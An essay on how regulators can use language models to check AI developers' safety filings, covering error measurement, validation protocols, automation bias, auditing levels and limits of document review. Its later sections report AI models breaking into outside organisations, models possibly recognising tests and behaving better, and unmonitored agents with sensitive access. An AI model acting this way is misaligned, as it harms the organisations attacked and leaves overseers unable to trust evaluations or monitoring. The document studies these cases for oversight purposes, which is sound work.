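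| Incident | Outside evidence before OpenAI's disclosure | What a comparison could have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face** | The company's announcement of 16 July | An attack by an unidentified developer's agents, five days early |
| **German wiki** | Posts on the wiki; researchers' findings | Unexplained agent activity with no matching report |
| **Medicare** | None known | Nothing |

The Hugging Face case also shows that the software must accept reports of incidents in which the agents' developer is unknown. With such a report, an agency could have asked every frontier developer whether the agents were theirs.

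In all three cases, people at OpenAI knew something was wrong before the company disclosed it, so a report from an employee could have alerted a regulator earliest. For the Medicare breach, such a report may have been the only way to alert one. Since employees' reports should stay out of shared systems, an official should compare them with filings by hand or on a separate system. California also lets members of the public, including victims and researchers, report critical safety incidents directly.

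News coverage is a weaker check on failures that attract little attention. Mengesha and colleagues point out that an incident reaches a public database only if someone detects it, attributes it to AI, records it and discloses it, and the database then adds it. Dramatic events in English-speaking countries are much more likely to be included than slow or diffuse harm.

An agency can use the overlap between two lists of incidents to estimate how many are on neither, as epidemiologists do to estimate uncounted cases of a disease. Suppose developers file 20 incidents, other sources reveal 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The filings then contain two-thirds of the incidents that other sources found. If they also contain two-thirds of all incidents, the total is 30, and five are on neither list. This assumes that the lists are independent. Conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear on both,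 so the true total is probably higher.

Many incidents may go unfiled. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. Many of these would probably fall outside the current legal definitions. Arnold and Llerena would widen the definitions to include unexpected behaviour and security failures that cause no harm, with longer deadlines for less urgent events.

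A wider reporting duty would give regulators more reports to sort, but could make developers less open if they expect each report to be used against them. In UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), Laseter warns that badly designed rules could discourage voluntary reporting. The Commission has tried to reduce that fear. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, it made clear when it published its template for serious incidents that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

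## Measuring the errors and arranging human checks

Published tests show which errors an agency can expect, but it can't take its error rates from them, because they used other models and documents. The largest body of evidence concerns legal research tools, which answer lawyers' questions from databases of cases and statutes.

### What tests of legal research tools found

In late 2023 and early 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate American legal research, began selling tools that combine a language model with retrieval. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such claims with 202 questions, which they registered in advance so that the results couldn't influence which questions they used. Some questions came from bar exams, others concerned law that varied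 between courts or had recently changed, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers read every answer and counted it as hallucinated if it contained even one hallucination.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lexis+ AI** | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| **Westlaw AI-Assisted Research** | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| **Ask Practical Law AI** | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated more often than any of the three. Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column, but only because it so often refused to answer or gave no sources. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated. An agency should therefore count "cannot tell" answers separately, since a model that gives many of them can have a low overall error rate even if its other answers are often wrong.

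Many of the errors were hard to spot. Westlaw's tool stated that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, though a state court cannot do that on federal law. The tools also confused what a party had argued with what the court had decided. A model reading a system card could similarly mistake an outside evaluator's recommendation for the developer's commitment.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because LexisNexis released a new version of its tool within months and models have improved much since. Neither company took part in the comparison that the testing company Vals AI published in October 2025. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), three smaller legal tools and ChatGPT scored between 79% and 81% for accuracy, while lawyers using traditional research scored 71%.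 (LawNext reports 210 questions, and Vals AI's *Industry Reports* lists 200.) The lawyers still did better on about a third of the question types. The tools scored an average of 11 points lower on questions that covered several states, which matters to an agency that wants to compare a filing with the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

Reviewing a filing differs from legal research because the agency supplies the document. An earlier Vals report, from February 2025, included similar tasks, such as extracting facts from documents and answering questions about them. AI tools beat lawyers on four of the report's seven tasks, according to Intellek's *Legal AI in 2025* (2025). LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, also mostly supplies the text to analyse. By October 2026, the best model had scored 88.56%, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*, so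 it got about one answer in nine wrong.

### Invented sources, unsupported claims and omissions

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of court cases involving AI hallucinations. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the database had 2,334 entries by late November 2026, but that the quarterly count had fallen over the year from 462 to 435 and then 376. Charlotin mainly credits better models, though more careful lawyers would also lower the count.

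Besides invented cases, the errors include real authorities cited for claims they don't support. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) notes that 933 of the database's entries involved this error when it had 2,203 in total. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which a lawyer who had filed invented quotations submitted a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

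| Error | In a court brief | In the review of a filing | What catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Invented source** | A case that doesn't exist | A quotation that isn't in the filing | A text search |
| **Unsupported claim** | A real case that held the opposite | A real quotation that doesn't show the element is present | A person who reads the passage in context |
| **Omission** | A relevant case left out | A gap or caveat that the model doesn't mention | Planted omissions; audits of "no problem" answers |

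Invented sources matter least when the agency gives the model the document, because software can check that every quotation appears in it. They remain a risk when the model cites the law. The FDA's Elsa, for example, made up guidance documents.

Unsupported claims and omissions matter most, and they are related because when an element is missing, a model may offer the closest passage it can find and call the element present. Demir tested this tendency with 5,314 extracts from court opinions. Each extract cited a case, and the model had to choose which of several holdings (rulings on a point of law) the court had cited the case for. For 1,670 extracts, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six language models chose a wrong holding for 38% to 86% of those extracts.

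The six language models were mostly small, cheap ones run at low reasoning settings, so the best models would probably do better. Jev, a new kind of model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, chose a wrong holding in only 30% of the extracts where the right one was missing. But it answered "none of these" in 26% of the extracts where the right holding was present, compared with under 8% for every language model. An agency faces the same trade-off when it decides how readily its software should report that an element is missing.

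### A worked example

Suppose an agency uses a model to check 12 developers' frameworks against 40 required elements, for a total of 480 checks. In 48 of those checks, the element is missing. The model flags 85% of the missing elements (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of the elements that are present.

The model finds about 41 of the 48 gaps (0.85 × 48) and misses about 7. It also raises about 22 wrong flags (0.05 × 432). Officials therefore receive 62 or 63 flags, of which about 41 are right, so precision is about 65%.

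If developers improve their frameworks, precision falls even though the model is no worse:

| Elements truly missing | Gaps found | Gaps missed | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **96 (20%)** | 82 | 14 | 19 | 81% |
| **48 (10%)** | 41 | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| **24 (5%)** | 20 | 4 | 23 | 47% |
| **12 (2.5%)** | 10 | 2 | 23 | 30% |

With 12 gaps, seven in ten flags are wrong. Officials might conclude that the software has broken or start dismissing its flags without reading them. An agency should therefore track recall and the false-alarm rate separately and expect precision to fall as filings improve.

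The agency could also make the model more suspicious. Suppose a stricter prompt raises recall to 95% but also raises false alarms to 15%. With 48 gaps, the model would miss about five fewer and raise 43 more wrong flags. Demir scores systems by giving the more serious error a weight, k, and the same method works here:

cost = k × missed gaps + wrong flags

The stricter prompt is better if a missed gap is more than nine times as bad as a wrong flag. With only 12 gaps, a missed gap would have to be more than 39 times as bad. Because the better prompt depends on this ratio, k, the agency should choose k before it sees the results.

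### A validation protocol

An agency can measure its own error rates in six steps:

1. Two lawyers label a sample of real filings separately, without seeing the model's answers, and a third settles their differences.
2. Staff plant omissions in copies of complete filings.
3. The model answers every question several times, each time in a new session.
4. A second model, from another maker, answers the same questions.
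5. Once the system is in use, officials audit a random sample of its "no problem" answers.
6. The agency repeats the first four steps whenever the model, the prompt or the checklist changes, reusing the lawyers' labels where the questions are the same.

As a comparison for step 1, Magesh and colleagues had a fourth person relabel 48 of their answers using only the written rules. The new labels matched the originals 85.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. If an agency's lawyers agree much less than that, the question is probably unclear, and the agency should rewrite it before attributing errors to the model. Staff should also write their prompts using one part of the sample and measure errors on the rest. Otherwise they may fit the prompts to the test data.

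Planted omissions are necessary because real filings contain too few gaps to measure recall precisely. If a model finds 41 of 48 known gaps, its true recall could plausibly be from 73% to 93%. If it finds 170 of 200, the range narrows to 79–89%.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in extracts from real appeal briefs written before ChatGPT existed. When they invented a citation, they changed every mention of it in the brief so a model couldn't find the error by comparing pages. Staff who plant an omission likewise need to delete every passage that covers the element, or the element will still be present. Staff can also plant subtler changes, such as turning "will" into "may".

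That study's results are close to those in the worked example. GPT-5, with tools for searching legal databases, found 84% of the planted errors, but only 41% of its flags were right. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had lower recall (63%) but higher precision (76%). GPT-5's recall was 95% for altered quotations, 83% for misrepresented content and 53% for wrong page numbers, so an agency should measure recall for each type of element. Liu and colleagues planted errors in half the extracts, far more than anyone would expect in real briefs. An agency can measure recall with a test like this, but it has to calculate precision from the share of gaps it expects in real filings.

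Liu and colleagues also examined why GPT-5 missed some errors. In 37% of the misses, it reached its limit of 30 steps before checking the citation. In another 31%, it failed in simpler ways, such as stopping before verifying every citation. Ordinary code can catch some of these failures by confirming that 480 questions produced 480 answers, and it can mark any unfinished check as "cannot tell".

Repeat runs identify answers that change from one run to the next, and these should go to an official. They can't identify mistakes that the model makes every time, a limit that also applied to the repeat runs in Zhu's study of framework revisions.

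Step 5 needs a large sample. In the worked example, the model gives about 418 "no problem" answers, and 7 of them are wrong. An official who audits 50 at random has about a 40% chance of finding none of the 7, and would need to audit about 145 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Finding no errors in an audit of 50 would also be consistent with more than 20 missed gaps. Audits therefore work better for large sets of documents, such as California's quarterly risk summaries, than for a dozen frameworks that officials can read in full.

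An agency should test any replacement for its model before switching, because newer models aren't always better. Liu and colleagues asked eight successive versions of ChatGPT to draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% with early versions to 1.23% with one from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The agency should also use a fixed version of its model where the vendor offers one.

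### Why agreement between models is not accuracy

If two models both report that a framework covers theft by insiders, they may both be right, or they may both have misread the same vague sentence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the standard formula for how often two reviewers make the same mistake. For missed gaps, it is

share both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

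where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of gaps that each model misses, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. At 0, the errors are unrelated. At 1, two equally accurate models miss exactly the same gaps.

In the worked example, each model misses 15% of the 48 gaps, or about seven. The second model would catch about six of the first model's seven misses if their errors were unrelated, and none if both models missed the same gaps.

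Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation for 15 open models judging whether simple statements were true, using both the models' written answers and readings of their internal activity. By one of the internal measures, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At those correlations, two models from the same family would both miss 3.3 gaps, and two from different families would both miss 2.7. Choosing the second model from another maker would therefore reduce the number of gaps that both miss by about half a gap.

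The study found the same thing directly. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false statements, compared with 8.9% for mixed pairs, and a different way of reading the models reversed the order. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that when two models were both wrong on a set of standard tests, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and coming from the same company added only about two percentage points. Larger panels don't solve the problem either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which nine leading models provided only about as much independent information as two.

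A second model is still worth having. Demir halved the number of wrong citations by accepting a language model's answer only when a model like Jev agreed. But officials would have more to read if they checked everything that either model flagged. In the worked example, they could receive up to about 42 wrong flags instead of 22. The second model's accuracy matters more than who made it, so an agency shouldn't choose a less accurate model just because a different developer made it.

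The software can check a model's answers without labels or a second model by asking whether the framework covers an element and, in a separate session, whether the framework fails to cover it. If the model answers "yes" to both, one answer must be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues used this method to find errors that two models shared. After they corrected for a tendency to say "yes", it exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. In the remaining errors, both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, so their answers were consistent.

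A model may also be too lenient when it reviews its own developer's filings. Gorbett and colleagues cite evidence that models prefer text they have written, but that is a different bias. An agency can test for leniency by changing the developer's name in copies of the same filing and comparing the model's answers.

### When people trust the software too much

Most of the protocol depends on a person noticing when the model is wrong. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. It leads people to follow wrong advice and overlook problems the system didn't flag, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In the worked example, an official could accept some of the 22 wrong flags or fail to look for the 7 missed gaps. Missed gaps are the greater danger because more than 98% of the "no problem" answers are right, so an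 official who has confirmed a hundred of them has little reason to read the next one carefully.

The evidence for automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online participants, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. Experts doing their usual kind of work showed much weaker bias or none. This is encouraging for an agency with experienced lawyers, but less so for an emergency agency whose staff have never assessed an AI developer.

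Evidence on time pressure is also mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on doctors who examine tissue samples, cites one study in which people relied more on automation when rushed and another in which they relied on it less. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether an official with a 24-hour incident notice will check the model's answer more or less carefully than usual.

Trials with doctors show that adding a person doesn't necessarily improve on the model's results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In the first, doctors with access to GPT-4 were not significantly better at diagnosis than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In the second, GPT-4 improved doctors' treatment decisions but made them slower. In the third, from 2026, doctors did better with AI whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but they didn't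 clearly beat the AI alone. An agency should therefore measure the errors that the official and the model make together, as well as those the model makes alone.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that people over-rely on a model less when they make their own decision before seeing its recommendation. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, but they help when checking the answer is much easier than doing the task from scratch. When a model reviews a filing, an official can check an answer of "present" by reading one quotation, but can check "missing" only by searching the document. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a related design that shows reviewers what a summary leaves out and which of its claims lack support.

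Asking officials to answer all 480 questions before seeing the model's answers would remove most of the time savings. The agency could ask them to do so only for a random tenth of the questions and for the few elements that matter most, such as how the developer protects unreleased weights. It could also include some of the planted omissions in the officials' normal work and record how many they catch. If officials almost never overrule the model and miss most of the planted omissions, they are approving its answers without checking them.

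### What fairness requires when a finding began as a flag

A flag is a reason to read a document, not evidence that a developer broke the law. An official who has read the flagged framework should be able to state and prove the finding without mentioning the model. For example, if the framework doesn't cover theft of weights by insiders, the official can cite the framework itself as evidence. The agency couldn't defend a finding in court if its only evidence were that a model scored the security section 2 out of 5.

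The developer must also have a chance to respond. Article 101 of the AI Act requires the Commission to send a developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can seek penalties, and only through a civil lawsuit, where the developer can contest the evidence. Even in an informal enquiry, the agency should tell the developer which required element is at issue and which version of the document and passages it considered.

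An official must write the reasons for a decision and check every source they cite. Public authorities can make the same mistakes as private lawyers. In a case England's High Court heard in 2026, a senior Crown prosecutor relied on a precedent that didn't exist, and two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". The citation apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

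Enforcement can treat developers unfairly even when a person reviews every flag. For example, if the model found gaps more reliably in numbered lists than in long prose, developers who write clearly would face more enforcement, even if every finding were correct. Before acting on a gap in one framework, the agency should therefore have an official check the same element in all 12.

For each finding, the agency should keep the prompt, the answer and the model's version. A court may want to know how an investigation began, and the agency can then ask for limits on who sees the prompts. If a later test shows that a model regularly misread one element, the records also let staff find and recheck every decision that relied on its answers, including cases where it reported no problem.

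## What documents alone cannot establish

The error rates an agency can measure describe how accurately its software reads filings. Lawyers label the test sample using the same documents the model is given, so the test counts a correct reading of a false statement as a success. The fourth level of question, whether a statement is true, needs evidence from outside the filing.

Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure that its models had broken into three outside organisations was specific, and nothing on the public record contradicted it, but it was incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in a test, and that the search missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while collecting transcripts for METR,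 and it included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged, and found no further case of similar severity.

Flawless software couldn't have found the fourth break-in in July's text, because Anthropic didn't yet know about it.

### How a complete filing can still be wrong

Honest mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in that report that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. It then retroactively changed its rating for risks from known chemical and biological weapons. During those months, a filing could have accurately described how Anthropic designed the filters and still been wrong about what they caught.

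Developers can also misjudge why a model did something. Anthropic told Congress that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" that had connected the tests to the internet. It later retreated from this explanation, according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin of Encode, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). By September Anthropic had judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

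A developer can depart from its policy without changing the policy. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's August report disclosed an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. The August report also has a long appendix on how Anthropic monitors internal use, which a reviewer using a checklist would correctly mark as present. Outsiders know about the unmonitored agents only because Anthropic disclosed them.

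SaferAI acknowledges a similar limit in its scores for 12 safety frameworks. A developer can earn credit for promising outside audits, but the scores can't show whether it then hires competent and independent auditors.

Weak tests are another source of error. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, and METR concluded that it couldn't set an upper limit without harder tasks. It still thought the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgment relied partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. If a developer reports only that its model stayed below a threshold on a test, an official can't tell whether the model lacked the ability or the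 test failed to draw it out.

A model may also recognise tests of its behaviour and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of being tested "may be more prevalent than we believe". METR (2026) had raised the same concern in March about the assessment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Finally, a developer can select or summarise results in a way that misleads readers. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited a staff survey as evidence that its models couldn't automate research. METR (2026) reviewed that section and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought that the survey had too few respondents, and that its questions were too coarse, to provide much evidence about risk. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including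 its own tests. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report to go on. A reviewer therefore needs to record separately whether a conclusion seems right and whether the filing supports it.

The August report is a subtler example. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure "plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was consistent with the private estimate, so even a reviewer who compared the two versions might not have flagged it as false. But a reader of the public version would have had little reason to suspect the figure was so close to two.

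### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is the best recent test of what expert readers can learn from a developer's own account. The 186-page report they reviewed covers February to July 2026. In the section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low, up from very low six months earlier.

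Anthropic supported this rating with eight claims, which combine three main kinds of argument:

- The models probably lack strong covert capabilities, so they would struggle to do serious harm without anyone noticing.
- Severe misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is unlikely, given its experience with earlier models, its training methods and its tests of the models' behaviour.
- If a model did misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

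Jurkovic and colleagues, who are specialists, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included passages that the public couldn't read. They called their review "relatively lightweight", and they didn't have the wider access that Anthropic has since promised to outside evaluators.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A method that would give a reassuring result whether or not a model was dangerous provides weak evidence of safety, however carefully the developer describes the result.

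The structure of Anthropic's argument helps explain why this is hard to fix by writing more. Anthropic claims that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely", but none of the four supporting arguments establishes more than "unlikely", and two establish only "somewhat unlikely". Several modest arguments can add up to a strong one only if they don't share a flaw. For example, if models behave well because they recognise tests, both the latest behavioural tests and the good record of earlier models could be misleading. A language model could lay out these dependencies for an official, but someone would have to study Anthropic's models to find out whether the flaw exists.

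The internal version also included examples of Anthropic's monitoring that had been withheld from the public, and these led METR to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A review of the public version alone would therefore have been too favourable about monitoring, which is meant to catch what tests miss. An agency that has only the public text should treat its conclusions about security and monitoring as provisional, because developers have good reasons to redact details of both.

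An agreement that rests on limited capabilities won't last long either, because each stronger model needs a new argument and the tests that supported the old one stop being informative. According to the blog post on the August report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had already saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to measure further progress.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback. The August report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. That review may help Anthropic find gaps in its reasoning, but Claude's approval is not independent evidence because Claude is the model family under assessment.

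### Levels of access and what each can confirm

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to rate how much confidence an outside check deserves.

| Level | What auditors receive | What they can confirm that reading cannot | What they can still miss | Rough cost |
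|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1: limited** | API access to several versions of a model, written statements and some interviews, over weeks or a few months | Whether standard tests reveal dangerous abilities; whether basic safeguards fail | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| **AAL-2: moderate** | Deeper access to models, samples of logs, decision records, past incidents and staff from several teams, over months | Whether the developer's tests give the results it reported; whether staff followed the release process; whether the tested model is the one in use | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
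| **AAL-3: high** | Full access to models and authority to examine any process, over several years | Whether there were major undisclosed training runs; whether earlier findings still hold | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| **AAL-4: very high** | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and inspections at short notice by several independent teams | Whether there are even small hidden training runs, assuming the developer is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

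The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for the problems described above. Auditors take most of the developer's statements on trust at AAL-1, but at AAL-2 they rerun a sample of its tests, which can expose selectively reported results, and compare decision records with the written policy. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January, they thought AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-2026, but considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

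The contributors describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. By those estimates, auditing a dozen developers once each at AAL-1 would cost between $3.6 million and $7.2 million in total. Several contributors work at organisations that evaluate AI developers, including METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI, so they have an interest in growing demand for audits. But the limits listed for each level are specific enough for readers to judge for themselves, and those limits also apply to the work of the contributors' own organisations.

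METR's October review falls below AAL-1 because the reviewers had no access to a model. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 comes closer. METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, interviewed one employee, and could test the model through an API for ten business days. But most of the evidence came from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

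Between August and October, METR had wider access for a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Brinsa, it received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with researchers, but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. This access doesn't fit neatly into any AAL, since METR learned more about the company than AAL-1 requires but could do less with the models.

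Wider access changed one of the conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) left considerable uncertainty. Most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but the team wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. The public can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic said it did to avoid helping other developers move faster. Readers must therefore trust the evaluator instead of the developer. That is an improvement if the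 evaluator is competent and independent, but a regulator should insist on seeing the unredacted version.

Outside evaluators' access is still expanding. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). The arrangement is voluntary, so a regulator can't rely on other developers to offer the same.

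### From a flag to verification

In the EU, the AI Office doesn't have to wait for an invitation. Suppose its software notices that a developer describes its monitoring of internal use in detail but never gives the share of harmful actions the monitor catches. The Office could proceed in five steps:

1. An official asks the developer informally whether it has the figure. The answer may be in a document that the software didn't have.
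2. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission sends a request under Article 91 of the AI Act. It can demand the documentation that the Act requires and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline.
3. Officials check the answer against records that staff made at the time. For monitoring, these could include every alert from a week that the Office chooses, what staff did about each, and the results of tests in which someone planted harmful behaviour.
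4. If that information isn't enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts.
5. If the evidence points to a violation, the Commission can start the procedure for imposing a fine.

The third step matters because a developer's answer to a general question about its monitoring is no more reliable than the explanation in its filing. The requests sent in August 2026 were a reasonable start, but they asked only in general terms how developers protect and monitor their models. Old alerts are harder to improve after the fact, and a week that the developer didn't choose is less likely to be its best.

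Article 92 also allows officials to evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel, even if the paperwork is in order. Such an evaluation is suited to checking claims about what a model can do, but it can't show whether an executive read a risk assessment before a release. For that, officials need minutes, emails and accounts from the people involved.

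Illinois's yearly audits, which start in 2028, will take place whether or not anyone has flagged a problem. They can find problems that don't show up in filings, but their value will depend on what the auditor is allowed to see. An auditor who reads policies and interviews a few managers would give less assurance than AAL-1. The state should therefore ask each auditor to list the records, models and staff it requested access to, and to note which requests the developer refused. A language model can check that the list is included and compare it with the previous year's.

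California is building up a supply of verifiers through two laws signed in 2026, described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors who assess compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. As the governor's office describes them, neither law requires a frontier developer to hire a verifier.

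A report that the state published on 18 November recommends closing that gap. Its main proposals are:

- The state, rather than each company, would set baseline safety standards.
- Developers would undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment.
- Developers would report more kinds of safety incident and have verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
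- The state could cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

These recommendations are not law. Standards set by the state would also change what software can check, because a framework that now passes by promising little and so avoiding conflicts would fail against a common baseline.

Whichever route a regulator uses, it also needs to check the auditor's independence. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that developers can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between audit roles and the industry. They also call for ways of paying auditors that reduce their dependence on the companies they audit. A regulator's software can look for disclosures of financial ties, but an official has to find out whether the auditor left any out.

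### Does the threat of punishment make filings truthful?

One could reply that filings don't need to be verified one by one, because developers know that their statements stay on record and that false ones are punishable. The law partly supports this. SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. In the EU, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to an Article 91 request.

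Finance provides indirect evidence that liability restrains what companies write. After investors began using software to count negative words, companies in industries with a high risk of lawsuits cut those words less than other companies did. What companies publish can also be used against them in court. California's attorney general cites OpenAI's public assurances about secure testing in his lawsuit, but they became useful evidence only after the attack on Hugging Face cast doubt on them.

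The threat also has no effect on sincere errors. California's ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's July disclosure of three incidents would probably qualify, since staff had searched 141,000 transcripts before publishing it. The EU standard is stricter because it covers negligence, but a careful developer can still be wrong. Removing these protections would be unwise, because a developer that could be fined for every honest mistake would have good reason to search less thoroughly for incidents and write less about them.

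Liability also does little to prevent selective wording. An estimate of 1.97 is below two, so a lawyer could defend the public sentence in the August report, even though METR found it less informative than it could have been.

Deterrence also depends on the size of the penalty. The lowest annual revenue that makes a developer "large" under SB 53 is $500 million, and a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that. If the chance of detection were one in ten, the expected fine would be $100,000, less than the estimated price of an AAL-1 audit. Damage to the company's reputation could cost far more, but that also depends on someone finding out. Deterrence is therefore a reason to combine document review with some verification. Checking a few randomly chosen claims each year would make it riskier to falsify any claim.

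### Does paperwork replace safety work?

Critics of disclosure laws worry that developers will become good at producing documents instead of making their models safer. Brundage and colleagues share part of this concern and warn that auditing could become a checkbox exercise.

There is some evidence for it. Calvin, like Gallagher, considers Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework weaker than its voluntary policy, and adds that it contains nothing binding on the internal use of models. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the framework was necessary for flexibility. Both can be right, since a document that leaves room to adapt also leaves a regulator less to enforce. The staff survey in the February risk report is a clearer warning, because Anthropic could cite its results even though METR thought they provided little evidence about the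 level of risk.

A long report can also be inadequate. The August report has sections on its threat models, safeguards and limitations, and would do well on most checklists, yet METR found its misalignment section far from adequate. If an agency rewarded completeness, it would encourage developers to write more sections like that one.

But preparing evidence for outsiders can also lead to real safety work. Anthropic's staff found the fourth break-in while collecting transcripts for METR, which led to a search more than 3,000 times as large as the first. METR's criticism of the February report also prompted changes. METR reviewed a second version and expected the public report to reflect that version. Both benefits came from outsiders who wanted the underlying evidence or could tell that it was weak.

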